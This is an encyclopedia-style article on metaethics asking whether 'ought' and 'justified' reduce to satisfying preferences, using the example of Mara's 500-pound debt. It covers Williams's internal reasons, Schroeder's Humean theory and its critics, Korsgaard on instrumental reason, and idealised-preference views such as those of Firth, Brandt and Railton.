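# Whether "ought" and "justified" reduce to the satisfaction of preferences

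## The question, its terms and the main answers

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other normative claims mean, what state of mind people are in when they make them, and what, if anything, makes them true. One long-running dispute is about how these claims relate to preferences. Suppose that Mara owes a friend 500 pounds and has the money now, but could spend it on a trip instead. Someone who knows this says "Mara ought to repay" and "Mara's belief that the debt is due is justified". The speaker may be saying only that the repayment, or the belief, would satisfy somebody's preferences. The speaker may instead be voicing a preference of their own, as people do when they cheer. Or the remarks may state something that nobody's preferences determine. Philosophers have defended all of these positions, most of them in more than one version.

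### Normative terms

"Ought" and "justified" are normative terms, words people use to say what someone should do, believe or value. Other normative terms include "reason", "wrong" and "good". By contrast, the sentence "Mara borrowed 500 pounds" contains no normative terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* says, admittedly vaguely, that normative claims are those that guide actions or attitudes. Its examples include both moral claims, such as that adultery is wrong, and claims about belief, such as that nobody should believe something when the evidence as a whole is decisively against it.

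A fact can bear on a normative question without being a normative fact. In *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, Väyrynen gives the example of kicking someone's shins just for fun. The fact that the kick was for fun is not normative, but it may be why the kick was wrong. Likewise, the loan is an ordinary event with a date and an amount, but it may be why Mara ought to pay.

Some uses of "ought" are not very puzzling. A chess player ought not to move a rook diagonally, and other players can criticise one who does, but a person who cares nothing for chess makes no serious mistake in ignoring the rule. Philosophers call this formal normativity and contrast it with a robust or authoritative kind, which they usually attribute to morality and self-interest. The dispute about preferences is mostly about the robust kind. Finlay (2024) thinks philosophers have kept repeating the same debate, first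 about "ought", then "value", then "reasons", then "justification", and he blames an ambiguity that runs through all normative language. His diagnosis is disputed, but it is a good reason to define the terms early.

### Two kinds of reason

The word "reason" can mean a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of an action or belief, or a motivating reason, which is the consideration that moves a person. If Mara repays because she hopes to borrow a larger sum next month, that hope is her motivating reason, but it doesn't settle whether she has a normative reason to repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. That the tax will reduce child obesity may be a good reason for it, but it isn't the reason she acts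 on.

Motives and normative reasons can each occur without the other. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, imagines jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The jumper has a motive but no normative reason, only the impression of having one. If the canal is frozen and the jumper hasn't noticed, there is also a normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate the jumper, who is unaware of it.

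Normative reasons can conflict. Mara has a reason to go on the trip, because it would be fun, and a reason to repay the money instead, because she owes it. On a simple picture, she ought to repay if and only if the reasons for repaying outweigh the reasons against. If neither set of reasons outweighs the other, she may repay, but it is not the case that she ought to.

There are also reasons for belief. One example, from Parfit (2001), is the fact that someone's fingerprints are on a gun. In Mara's case, it might be the fact that there is a message in which she agreed to repay by the end of the month. Calling her belief justified means, roughly, that such facts support it well enough.

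### Desire, preference and satisfaction

"Desire" has a broader meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. It covers any state of wanting, caring or aiming that moves a person towards an outcome, so a settled concern for a friend's finances counts as well as a craving for gin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Mara can therefore want her friend to have the money back even when Mara is asleep or feels nothing at the thought. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, likewise describes an account that defines desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action, and not by any particular feeling.

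Some philosophers hold instead that to desire something is to believe that it is good. Anyone who accepts this view will struggle to use desire to explain "good" in wholly non-normative terms, since desire would already involve the notion of goodness.

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. Mara may desire both to repay and to travel, but she cannot afford both, and she prefers the one she ranks higher.

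The word most likely to mislead is "satisfaction". On the standard view,

a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* is the case.

Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends this view and describes it as purely semantic. On this view, whether a desire is satisfied depends only on whether its content is true, not on the person's state of mind. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, likewise says that fulfilment requires no feeling of being fulfilled. Suppose Mara wants her friend to have the 500 pounds by Friday, schedules a transfer and forgets about it. When the money arrives on Thursday, her desire is satisfied, though she feels nothing. If instead the transfer fails but a faulty confirmation leaves her contented, her desire is unsatisfied. So a philosopher who explains "ought" by the satisfaction of preferences does not thereby explain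 it by pleasure or peace of mind.

On Heathwood's theory of well-being, what is good for a person is getting what that person wants. The economist John Harsanyi held a similar view. This theory does not settle whether "ought" reduces to preferences. Someone can accept that the trip would be better for Mara, because she wants it more, and still hold that she ought to repay.

### Three things "reduces to" can mean

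In this debate, a reduction accounts for normative facts or words wholly in non-normative terms. The claim that "ought" reduces to the satisfaction of preferences may be about a word, a property, or an explanation, and these are easy to confuse.

The claim about the word "ought" is that "Mara ought to repay" means the same as "repaying would satisfy such-and-such preferences". Heathwood's *Reductionism in Ethics* calls claims of this type analytic and compares them with the statement that a triangle is a three-sided polygon. If such a claim is true, people can find that out by understanding the words and thinking. This is the kind of claim that G. E. Moore targeted with his open question argument, which is that one can always sensibly ask whether something that fits a proposed definition of "good" is good.

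A philosopher can hold that two terms differ in meaning but refer to the same property. Water is H2O, yet people used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing about hydrogen. Heathwood calls reductions of this kind synthetic, and one of his examples of a reductive claim is that being morally wrong just is being generally disapproved of. Similarly, "what Mara ought to do" and "what would satisfy these preferences" might refer to one property, even if a fully competent speaker had never connected them. Philosophers sometimes distinguish defining a word from defining the thing. *Lecture 24* (2023), a set of notes from a metaphysics course, attributes to Gideon Rosen the view that people who ask "What is justice?" want a definition of justice itself, which he calls a real definition.

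Heathwood points out that identity alone is not quite enough for a reduction, because identity is symmetric. If wrongness is the same property as being disapproved of, then being disapproved of is the same property as wrongness. The reductionist wants to explain wrongness in terms of being disapproved of, not the reverse.

The claim about explanation is that Mara ought to repay because of, or in virtue of, facts about preferences. Rosen's *Metaphysical Dependence* (2010) defends this way of talking against philosophers who dismiss it as unintelligible. Such an explanation does not require sameness of meaning. In Väyrynen's example, Kim did wrong to arrive late because she had promised to be on time, but nobody thinks that "wrong" means "contrary to a promise to be on time". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normativity, most philosophers who now explain normative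 facts by facts about minds do not want to explain normative concepts in the same way.

Explanation does not require identity either. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, brings this out with two forms of consequentialism, the theory that people ought to bring about the best outcome. Henry Sidgwick thought that there is one basic obligation, to maximise the good, and that every other obligation holds because, in the circumstances, meeting it is how one maximises the good. He left the basic obligation itself unexplained. Moore thought that maximising the good is what it *is* for an act to be obligatory. Asked why a particular act is obligatory, the two men would usually cite the same facts, yet only Moore offered an account of what obligation consists in. (It was not a reduction in the present sense, since his account used the word "good".)

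Philosophers who agree that Mara ought to repay because of the preferences involved can divide in the same way. One might say that everybody has a basic duty to satisfy preferences, and that repaying does so. On that view the duty itself rests on no preference, and "ought" is not reduced to the satisfaction of preferences. Another might make that reduction by saying that being what one ought to do just is being what satisfies preferences.

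### Reporting a preference and expressing one

A person who dislikes lying can say "I dislike lying", which reports her state of mind and is true or false like any other report. She can also boo when she hears a lie, which expresses the dislike without describing it. If she doesn't in fact mind lying, her report is false, whereas her boo is insincere but not a false statement. Sinclair, in *Ethical Subjectivism and Expressivism*, compares reporting to psychiatrists describing their patients' mental states, and expressing to football supporters cheering.

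Speaker subjectivism holds that "X is wrong" states that the speaker disapproves of X. Similarly, "Mara ought to repay" states that the speaker approves of her repaying, and is true if the speaker does approve. Speaker subjectivism is therefore a form of cognitivism, which holds that normative judgments are beliefs and can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that normative judgments are fundamentally attitudes, such as approval, preference or planning, rather than beliefs. Expressivism is the form of non-cognitivism that explains what normative sentences mean by the attitudes they express.

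People confuse speaker subjectivism with expressivism partly because subjectivists also think that speakers express approval, in the everyday sense that saying one approves is a way of expressing approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes the views by how speakers express the attitude. For the subjectivist, they do so by expressing a belief that they approve. For the expressivist, they express the approval directly, roughly as someone who says that grass is green expresses a belief about grass and not a belief about her beliefs.

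The two views also differ over translation. A speaker subjectivist can say that "Murder is wrong" means "I disapprove of murder". On Sinclair's reading, expressivists need not offer a rival paraphrase, such as "Boo to murder!". They explain why the sentence has its meaning by appeal to the attitude that people characteristically use it to voice. Some early non-cognitivists did offer a paraphrase, such as Rudolf Carnap, who held that "Killing is evil" means the same as "Do not kill". More recent non-cognitivists are also often willing to call normative judgments true, in a thin sense in which "It is true that Mara ought to repay" adds nothing to "Mara ought to repay".

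McPherson and Plunkett, in *The nature and explanatory ambitions of Metaethics*, construct a simple subjectivism about goodness in three steps. They start with an account of thought, on which to judge that something is good is to believe that one approves of it. They then add an account of talk, on which the sentence "x is good" has the content that its speaker approves of x. Last, they add an account of reality, on which for x to be good relative to a person just is for that person to approve of x. A theorist could stop after any of these steps, so the claim about meaning is separate from the claim about the property of goodness. McPherson and Plunkett report that most philosophers in the field find the resulting theory indefensible, partly because two people who seem to disagree would each be describing themselves.

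### The main answers

Applied to "Mara ought to repay", the principal views come to this:

- On the desire-based view, repaying would serve something that Mara herself desires, because all of her normative reasons depend on her own desires.
- On the idealised view, repaying is what Mara, or an impartial observer, would prefer under stated better conditions, such as full information.
- On Stephen Finlay's end-relational theory, repaying stands in a certain probability relation to an end that the context supplies, such as keeping a friend's trust.
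- On speaker subjectivism, the speaker approves of Mara's repaying.
- On expressivism, the speaker voices a preference or plan in favour of Mara's repaying, without reporting it.
- On the preference-independent view, repaying is what Mara ought to do, and this is so whatever she, the speaker or anyone else prefers.

It matters whose preferences count. Suppose that repaying would serve nothing Mara wants, but the speaker wants her to repay. A speaker subjectivist will count the remark as true and a desire-based theorist will not. On Finlay's theory, the remark's truth need not depend on either person's desires. In *Explaining Reasons* he treats a normative reason for action as an explanation of why the action would be good in some way, and analyses "good" by its relation to an end.

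Whether normative facts depend on preferences is a separate question from whether they reduce to anything. Heathwood mentions reductions to properties, such as minimising suffering, that do not depend on what anyone thinks of the act. A philosopher who identified rightness with such a property would be a reductionist but would still hold that rightness does not depend on preferences. Parfit rejected both this kind of reduction and reduction to preferences. He thought normative concepts were a fundamental category, like concepts of time or logic, and that we should not expect to explain them in other terms. Error theorists agree with him that normative thought commits people to normative facts, but they deny that there are any, so they think a speaker who says that Mara ought to repay is mistaken.

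The second remark, about Mara's belief, can be treated differently from the first. The desire-based theories that Parfit describes concern practical reasons, or reasons for acting, so someone could accept one of them and still hold that the message about the end of the month supports Mara's belief whatever she wants. But there is also some reason to treat the two remarks alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons suggests that an account of what it is for a fact to favour a response should arguably cover belief and feeling as well as action, since the fact that an election is coming seems to favour registering to vote in the same sense in which it favours fearing the outcome.

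## The view that "ought" reports what would satisfy the agent's own desires

Mara has a reason to repay because she wants to keep her friend's trust and repaying would help her keep it. Defenders of the desire-based view think that all of a person's reasons for action arise from that person's own desires in roughly this way. Many philosophers call it the Humean theory of reasons, although it is disputed whether David Hume held it. It is primarily a view about reasons, and it gives an account of "ought" only when combined with an account of how reasons weigh against each other.

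### Williams on gin, petrol and the army

Much of the modern debate goes back to Bernard Williams. Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, begins with a model that he considers too simple:

a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve some desire of that person's.

False beliefs are a problem for this model. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, and drinking it would serve that desire, so the simple model implies that he has a reason to drink it. Williams finds this very odd. It is more natural to say that the man thinks he has a reason but has none. Williams grants that if the man drinks the petrol, his desire and his belief explain why, just as they would if the belief were true. But he thinks that an account of reasons should bear on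 what it is rational to do, and not only on why people act as they do.

He therefore adds that a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is mistaken in thinking that the act would serve it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief. His desire for gin does not, but he is mistaken in thinking that drinking what is in the bottle would serve it. So he has no reason to drink it, though doing so would be rational given what he believes.

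The corrected model still allows for reasons that a person is unaware of, such as the reason not to jump into the frozen canal if the jumper wants to avoid injury. Williams thinks the unknown fact has to be fairly closely relevant to what the person is doing. If it isn't, we would say only that the person would have a reason if he or she knew the fact. Removing mistakes, as Williams does, is a smaller correction than working out what someone would prefer under full information.

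Williams calls everything that can move a person to act the person's "subjective motivational set". It includes ordinary desires as well as loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and dispositions to value things, none of which need be selfish. Deliberation can change the set. A person may find the most convenient way to get something, or a way to fit two aims together by pursuing one before the other. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may work out what would make it entertaining. Deliberation can also remove desires. If Mara pictures the trip in detail, with two long flights and nobody to travel with, she may stop wanting to go. Williams thinks there are no sharp boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, so it is sometimes indeterminate whether a person has a reason.

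Williams calls a reason internal if it depends on the person's motivational set in this way. An external reason would be one that a person has whether or not anything in the set supports it. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his own motives would never lead him to enlist. If his family say that there is a reason for him to enlist, they would not withdraw the claim on learning this, so they must mean an external reason.

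### The argument from explanation

Williams argues that claims like the family's are never true. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, then the person could act for that reason, and it would then figure in an explanation of the action.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what that person intentionally does.
3. An external reason claim is supposed to be true whatever motivates the person. So its truth can't by itself explain why Owen enlists, if he does. What might explain it is that he comes to believe the claim.
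4. It isn't enough that his family's stirring speeches give him this belief and the motivation to go with it. He has to acquire them by thinking about the matter correctly. So the external claim must imply that Owen would be motivated to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever he wanted to begin with.
5. Deliberation has to start from motivations that a person already has. If Owen could reason his way from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If he could not, there is no rational route to the new motivation.

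Williams concludes that external reason claims are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else, such as that things would be better if the person acted that way. He accepts that critics can still call someone selfish, cruel or imprudent, and may be right. But he rejects the further suggestion that the person is being irrational, which he calls "bluff".

On a common reading, the second premise assumes that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, which Thomas Nagel, Stephen Darwall and Jonathan Dancy have all denied. The first premise is also open to challenge, because it depends on what "could" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons, it is plausible that a person with a reason would be motivated by it if she were rational, or perhaps virtuous. But some people may be irrational or vicious because they lack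 certain desires, and they could then have reasons to do things they have no actual motive to do. To rule this out, Williams would need the stronger premise that people have reasons only where their actual psychology could lead them to act, and his opponents need not accept it. The fifth premise faces the same difficulty, since Darwall thinks that recognising a reason can itself give a rational person a new desire.

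Finlay proposed another reading of Williams's argument that doesn't need the claim about beliefs and desires. Williams allows that if Owen came to believe that family tradition is a reason to enlist, the belief could move him. But on this reading the belief would be false, because a reason just is something that would explain a person's being moved to act if the person deliberated soundly and without error, and the family tradition would not explain this in Owen's case. An opponent can reply that perhaps a reason explains why an act would be good, not why someone would do it. So the argument challenges defenders of external reasons to say what makes their claims true, but it does not refute someone who rejects its assumption about what reasons are.

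### Schroeder's definition

Mark Schroeder defends a desire-based view without relying on this argument, and he thinks many criticisms of it are fairly conclusive. In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, he starts with a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Something about their psychologies explains the difference, and Schroeder proposes that the same kind of thing explains every reason. He defends starting from Ronnie by arguing that, to find out what makes something a reason, one should compare people for whom it is a reason with people for whom it isn't. If everyone were descended from Eve, somebody studying ancestry would learn little from her case, because there would be nobody to compare her descendants with.

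Critics can agree that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party but explain it differently. Some think the pleasure he would get from dancing gives him the reason, and that his desire matters only because people usually want what they enjoy. Schroeder's opponents can also say there are two kinds of reason. He admits that there may be, but thinks it would be surprising if Ronnie's reason to go to the party and his reason not to murder had nothing in common that makes them both reasons.

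His definition comes from his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), which Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, quotes and criticises. What it is for a fact R to be a reason for a person X to do an act A is that, for some outcome p,

- X has a desire whose object is p, and
- R is true, and its truth partly explains why X promotes p by doing A.

To promote an outcome is to make it more likely than it would be if one did nothing. In symbols, doing A promotes p if and only if

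P(p, given that X does A) > P(p, given that X does nothing).

In Ronnie's case, R is the fact that there will be dancing at the party, A is going to the party, and p is that Ronnie dances. Ronnie desires p, and going makes p more likely, partly because of R, so R is a reason for him to go. Bradley has no desire to dance and wants to avoid it. Staying at home helps him do that, again partly because of R, so R is a reason for him to stay at home.

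Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, treats Ronnie's desire as a background condition, which must be in place for the fact about the dancing to be a reason but is not part of that reason. Similarly, a person must meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions aren't part of the president. Schroeder can therefore say that Mara's reason to repay is that her friend is relying on her, not that she wants to be trusted. Several desires can also support one reason. If Susan wants coffee and also wants to talk philosophy, and philosophers gather where there is coffee, then each desire makes the coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, and she would still have that reason if she lost either one.

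An act can promote something without being the best way to get it. Schroeder imagines a driver who would like to be home by six. One route will certainly get her there in time but is ugly, another is pretty and gives her an even chance, and a third is just as pretty but will certainly make her late. He thinks there must be some reason to take the second route, since it is better than the third, and that this holds even if the chance falls to one in a hundred.

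### From reasons to "ought"

Williams set the word "ought" aside in his paper, so the account of how reasons weigh against each other has to come from elsewhere. The traditional proposal is that a reason is weightier the stronger the desire behind it and the better the act promotes what the person desires. Schroeder calls this Proportionalism. The simplest way to make it precise is to multiply:

weight = increase in probability × strength of desire.

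Suppose that repaying, compared with keeping the money, raises the chance that Mara keeps her friend's trust by 0.7, and that her desire for his trust has strength 6. Keeping the money, compared with repaying, raises the chance of the trip by 0.7, and her desire for the trip has strength 5. If nothing else is at stake, then

repaying: 0.7 × 6 = 4.2

keeping the money: 0.7 × 5 = 3.5

so she ought to repay. If her desire for her friend's trust had strength 4 instead, repaying would score only 2.8, and she ought to keep the money. A change in the probabilities can have the same effect. With the original strengths, she ought to keep the money if repaying would raise the chance of keeping his trust by only 0.5, since 0.5 × 6 = 3.

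The calculation assumes that the strengths of different desires can be measured on one scale, which is not obvious. If they can, "Mara ought to repay" is a claim about her psychology and about what is likely to happen, and it contains no unexplained normative term. She can also believe it when it is false, for example if she overestimates how much her friend would mind. Many people will think the second verdict shows what is wrong with the desire-based view, because the debt is the same size as before and the only change is that Mara cares less about her friend's trust.

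### Why Schroeder rejects weighing by strength

In one of Schroeder's examples, his cousin Lucille wants above all else to be a successful axe-murderer, and staking out victims is a necessary means. If the weight of a reason depends on how strong the desire is and how well the action promotes it, then she ought, all things considered, to stake out victims. Schroeder wants to avoid such verdicts. He thinks it much clearer that this one is false than that she has no reason at all to stake out victims. Moral reasons create a similar problem, since the reason not to murder should be strong for everyone, however little some people care.

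Schroeder's other argument is about what weight is. A weighty reason is one that a person *ought* to place a lot of weight on when deciding, even if it has little influence on what they actually decide. That is already a normative claim, and Schroeder thinks that "ought" means the same here as in "Ronnie ought to go to the party". If so, a formula about strength of desire is the wrong kind of explanation of weight, because it would not work as an account of "ought" in general.

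He explains a reason's weight by further reasons to place more or less weight on it, rather than by the formula. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle. This is a good reason to believe that he stole the book. If Tom has an identical twin, your reason is worse, and a third identical brother makes it worse still. The twin's existence is a reason to place less weight on what you saw, though it is no evidence that Tom is innocent. If the twin is in Bangkok, that is a reason to place less weight on his existence.

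Explaining the weight of reasons by further reasons looks circular, because those reasons have weights too. Schroeder responds by defining "weightier" in two steps. One set of reasons is weightier than another if it contains at least one reason and the other contains none. Otherwise, we compare the reasons for placing more weight on each set, repeating this until one side has no reasons left.

Not every reason counts in these comparisons. If Ryan can't stand Katie, he may have plenty of reasons to ignore her need for help, but Schroeder regards them as reasons of the wrong kind. Since everyone who acts has to place weight on reasons, Schroeder thinks the right kind are those that everyone who deliberates shares. By the same argument, Mara's growing coolness towards her friend would not by itself weaken her reason to repay.

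Evers objects that ordinary decisions don't work like this. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, who had chocolate yesterday and likes variety, has an excellent reason to place more weight on liking vanilla, but not everybody shares it. He also doubts that the two-step definition works. Learning that Tom has a twin weakens your evidence without destroying it, so you still need to know how much weight is left, and you can't find that out by counting down to an empty set.

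A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Schroeder has not escaped Proportionalism. Suppose you already have a 50 per cent chance of getting what you want. You have no reason to do an act that would lower the chance to 49 per cent, because it doesn't promote what you want, but you have some reason to do one that would raise it to 51 per cent. The reason for the second act is therefore weightier. The same argument works for any two acts that differ in how likely they make an outcome, if the starting chance lies between the two likelihoods. Schroeder could reply that the order of the weights changes with the starting chance, but it is hard to see why it should. This is a strong objection to dropping *promotion* from the account of weight. The critic's case for keeping strength of desire is less direct. It depends on the idea that someone who explains reasons by attitudes should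 begin with preferences, whose rankings carry over to reasons, rather than with separate desires.

### Too many reasons

A person can want almost anything, so the desire-based view seems to imply that people have reasons they don't have. Schroeder's aunt Margaret wants to recreate a picture from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars, and the view seems to give her a reason to start building a spacecraft in her back garden. Such cases count only against someone who thinks that a desire is enough for a reason. Williams claimed only that reasons require some suitable motivation, but Schroeder's definition does make a desire enough, given a fact that explains how the act would promote what the person desires. Anyone who wants to reduce reasons to facts about desires needs some sufficient condition.

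Schroeder accepts that Margaret has a reason and tries to explain why saying so sounds absurd. People usually mention a reason to help someone decide, so listeners assume that the reason is worth considering. They assume this especially if the speaker doesn't say what the reason is, since there is some tiny reason to do nearly anything and mentioning that would be pointless. He tests the idea with the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds plainly false. It sounds a little less absurd once he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and even less absurd once he says that this is about as bad as reasons get. The explanation works only if the reason really is tiny. Margaret may want her picture on Mars more than anything, so the explanation won't help anyone who weighs reasons by strength of desire.

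But some of the unwanted reasons do not seem to be reasons at all, even weak ones. Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, imagines wanting to get to work in comfort on a day when it may rain. Making friends would help, because a friend might offer a lift. The facts that the insides of cars stay dry and that the government maintains the road both help explain why making friends would help. On Schroeder's definition, each of these facts is a reason to make friends. Gregory objects that they are not the right sort of fact to carry any weight in favour of making friends. Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, argues that the laws of nature will often count as reasons too, since they help explain why acts have the effects they do.

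Bedke also asks what reason Ronnie has to dance once he is on the dance floor. The definition requires the reason to be a fact that explains why his dancing makes it more likely that he dances. The best candidate seems to be that his dancing makes it the case that he dances, and nobody would offer that as a reason. Older desire-based views do better here, because on them Ronnie's reason can be that he wants to dance.

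A stricter definition might exclude the odd reasons, but Schroeder needs a permissive one. He hopes to show that some reasons, including moral ones, are reasons for everyone because practically any desire would support them. For example, even Mary's desire for new shoes gives her a reason to avoid false beliefs, because one mistake can lead to another and eventually to trouble buying them. McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, answers that false beliefs can help as well. Suppose your keys are in the kitchen, but you wrongly think Amy has them. You may find them sooner if you also wrongly think Amy is in the kitchen. If a remote chance of helping is enough, he argues, every consideration may turn out to be a reason for everyone to do everything. This is also a problem for Schroeder's account of weight, which relies on reasons that everyone shares.

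Evers raises a difficulty about what "doing nothing" means. If it means carrying on as before, and Mara already has the money, keeping it cannot make the trip more likely than doing nothing would. She would therefore have no reason to keep it, however much she wanted to travel. Comparing her two options with each other, as in the calculation above, avoids this problem. Schroeder could do the same, but when there are more than two options he would have to say which alternative to compare each one with, and the answer may affect which reasons a person has.

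Schroeder's reply to the spacecraft example is good, but it doesn't solve the problem with his definition. A defender of the desire-based view could tighten the definition and give up the claim that everyone has moral reasons, as Williams was prepared to do. Critics think this concedes too much, and they point to people who care nothing for others or even for their own future agony.

### Who says one ought to take the means to one's ends?

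Even if Mara wants her friend's trust and repaying is the way to keep it, someone might ask why that gives her a reason to repay. Korsgaard (1997), in *The normativity of instrumental reason*, observes that most philosophers assume practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and say little about why. Korsgaard argues that nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless some principles also tell them which ends to adopt.

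Korsgaard argues against the Humean that a rule gives no guidance if nobody can break it. If a person's ends are just whatever she in fact pursues, she can't break the rule that she ought to pursue them. Economists who define preference by choice face the same problem. If Mara books the trip, she thereby counts as preferring it, so whatever she does, she has done what she most prefers. To avoid this, the Humean has to distinguish what Mara really wants from what she pursues. But Korsgaard says the Humean then also needs the principle that Mara ought to pursue what she really wants, and that principle doesn't come from any of Mara's desires.

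In a related objection, Jean Hampton agreed that some reasons depend on desires, but thought they do so because there is a more basic reason to do what one desires, and that this reason does not depend on desire. If she is right, the desire-based view is false of at least one reason, and it is unclear why there should not be others.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks the distinction between ends and pursuits is easy to draw. He imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by avoiding conflict, when only standing up to her would work. Amelia is pursuing harmony, but what she values for its own sake counts against pursuing it. She can therefore be mistaken by her own standards, and we can see this without judging her ultimate ends.

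Hubin uses a comparison from the philosophy of law to answer the question of why her ends should have any authority. A statute is legally valid because it meets the standards of some more basic rule. According to H. L. A. Hart, that basic rule is itself neither valid nor invalid. People accept it, and validity within that legal system consists in meeting its standards. Likewise, Hubin says, a person's ultimate ends are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. For an act to be rationally advisable for that person is just for it to be suitably related to those ends. So no reason has to pass from the ends to the means, and the account is not missing a principle that would supply one.

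Schroeder gives the same kind of answer. According to the critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wants to avoid saying either that our reason to serve our desires depends on a further desire, or that it is the one reason that doesn't depend on desire at all. On his account, having a desire that an act would promote is part of what it *is* to have a reason. Mara's desires can therefore give her reasons without her needing a further reason to serve them, just as a figure with three straight sides needs nothing else to count as a triangle. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?* (2010), goes further and denies that there is a norm of the form "take the means to your ends". He argues that an acceptable norm must be one that people can reasonably be expected to follow but can also violate, and that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions.

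These replies answer Hampton if the proposed accounts of reasons are correct. Hubin and Schroeder deny her assumption that a desire can support a reason only with the help of another reason. But Hubin acknowledges that calling an act rationally advisable in his sense assesses it from the point of view of the agent's own values and does not endorse it. He would urge a committed Nazi to act against the reasons that the Nazi has in this sense. Similarly, a friend who grants that keeping the money would best serve everything Mara wants can still tell her, without contradiction, that she ought to repay it. Hubin can accept this because he is describing only one of the things that people mean by "ought". Schroeder would find it harder to accept, because he wants to explain all normative reasons for action and the "ought" that depends on them.

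## The view that "ought" reports what informed or impartial preferences would favour

Someone who tells Mara that she ought to repay, whatever she now wants, may still be talking about preferences, either those she would have if she understood her situation better or those of somebody with no stake in the matter. Idealised views appeal to preferences of these kinds. They usually go further than Williams's correction for false belief, because new information and experience can give people desires they never had.

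### Why actual preferences seem not to be enough

People want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People also fail to want things that would please them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it.

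On the simplest relativist view, an act is wrong "for you" if and only if you disapprove of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this makes everybody infallible about what is wrong for them. If Mara doesn't disapprove of keeping borrowed money, then keeping it isn't wrong for her, and she has nothing to learn by thinking about it. If wrongness depends instead on what she would disapprove of after learning more, she can be mistaken now and correct her view later.

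Michael Smith had another motive, which he explains in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), by Smith, Lewis and Johnston. He starts with three claims that seem plausible separately but are hard to combine: moral judgments are beliefs, anyone who makes one has some motivation to act on it, and motivation requires desire. Beliefs and desires are different states, so it is puzzling that a moral belief should bring a desire with it. But suppose that believing repaying is right means believing that one would want to repay if one were fully rational. Then a person who has this belief but no desire to repay is irrational by her own standards. The connection can still fail, as it sometimes does, in someone who is exhausted or in despair.

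### Whose preferences, and what improves them

The best-known proposals come from Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis, Smith and Harsanyi. They do not all explain the same word, but each becomes an account of "ought" if one adds that people ought to do what the informed or impartial preferences favour.

| | What the theory explains | Whose preferences count | What improves them |
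|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Which acts are right | Any ideal observer's | Knowledge of all non-moral facts, vivid imagination, no personal stake, no passion |
| Brandt | What is good | The person's own | Repeated and vivid exposure to relevant information |
| Railton | What is good for a person | Those of a better-informed version of the person, advising the actual one | Full and vivid information, no mistakes in reasoning |
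| Lewis | What is a value | Ours, about what to desire | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance |
| Smith | Which acts are morally desirable | Those that all fully rational agents would share | Information, correct deliberation and coherence among desires |
| Harsanyi | Which outcomes are morally better | Those of someone with an equal chance of being each person | Information, careful reasoning and impartiality |

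Jason Kawall explains that on ideal observer theories such as Firth's, acts are right *because* an ideal observer would favour them. If the observer favoured repaying a debt because it was already right, the observer's preference would be evidence of rightness but would not explain what rightness is.

Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. A woman bitten by a dog in childhood might lose her dislike of dogs after repeatedly and vividly calling to mind how seldom dogs bite. If the dislike survived, it would count as rational. Brandt proposed this to replace the ordinary notion of what is good, not to report what people already mean.

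Railton saw that an informed person may want things for herself that would be no use to her uninformed self. A fully informed Mara wouldn't want to check her bank balance, because she already knows it, but she would want the actual Mara to check. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want. His own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. With full information, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton assessed moral rightness from a social point of view that takes everyone's interests into account.

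Lewis analysed valuing something as desiring to desire it. An addict who craves a drug but hates the craving desires the drug without valuing it. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, a reprint) defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Smith doubted that a follower of Hume has any grounds for siding with the desire about desires when the craving is stronger.

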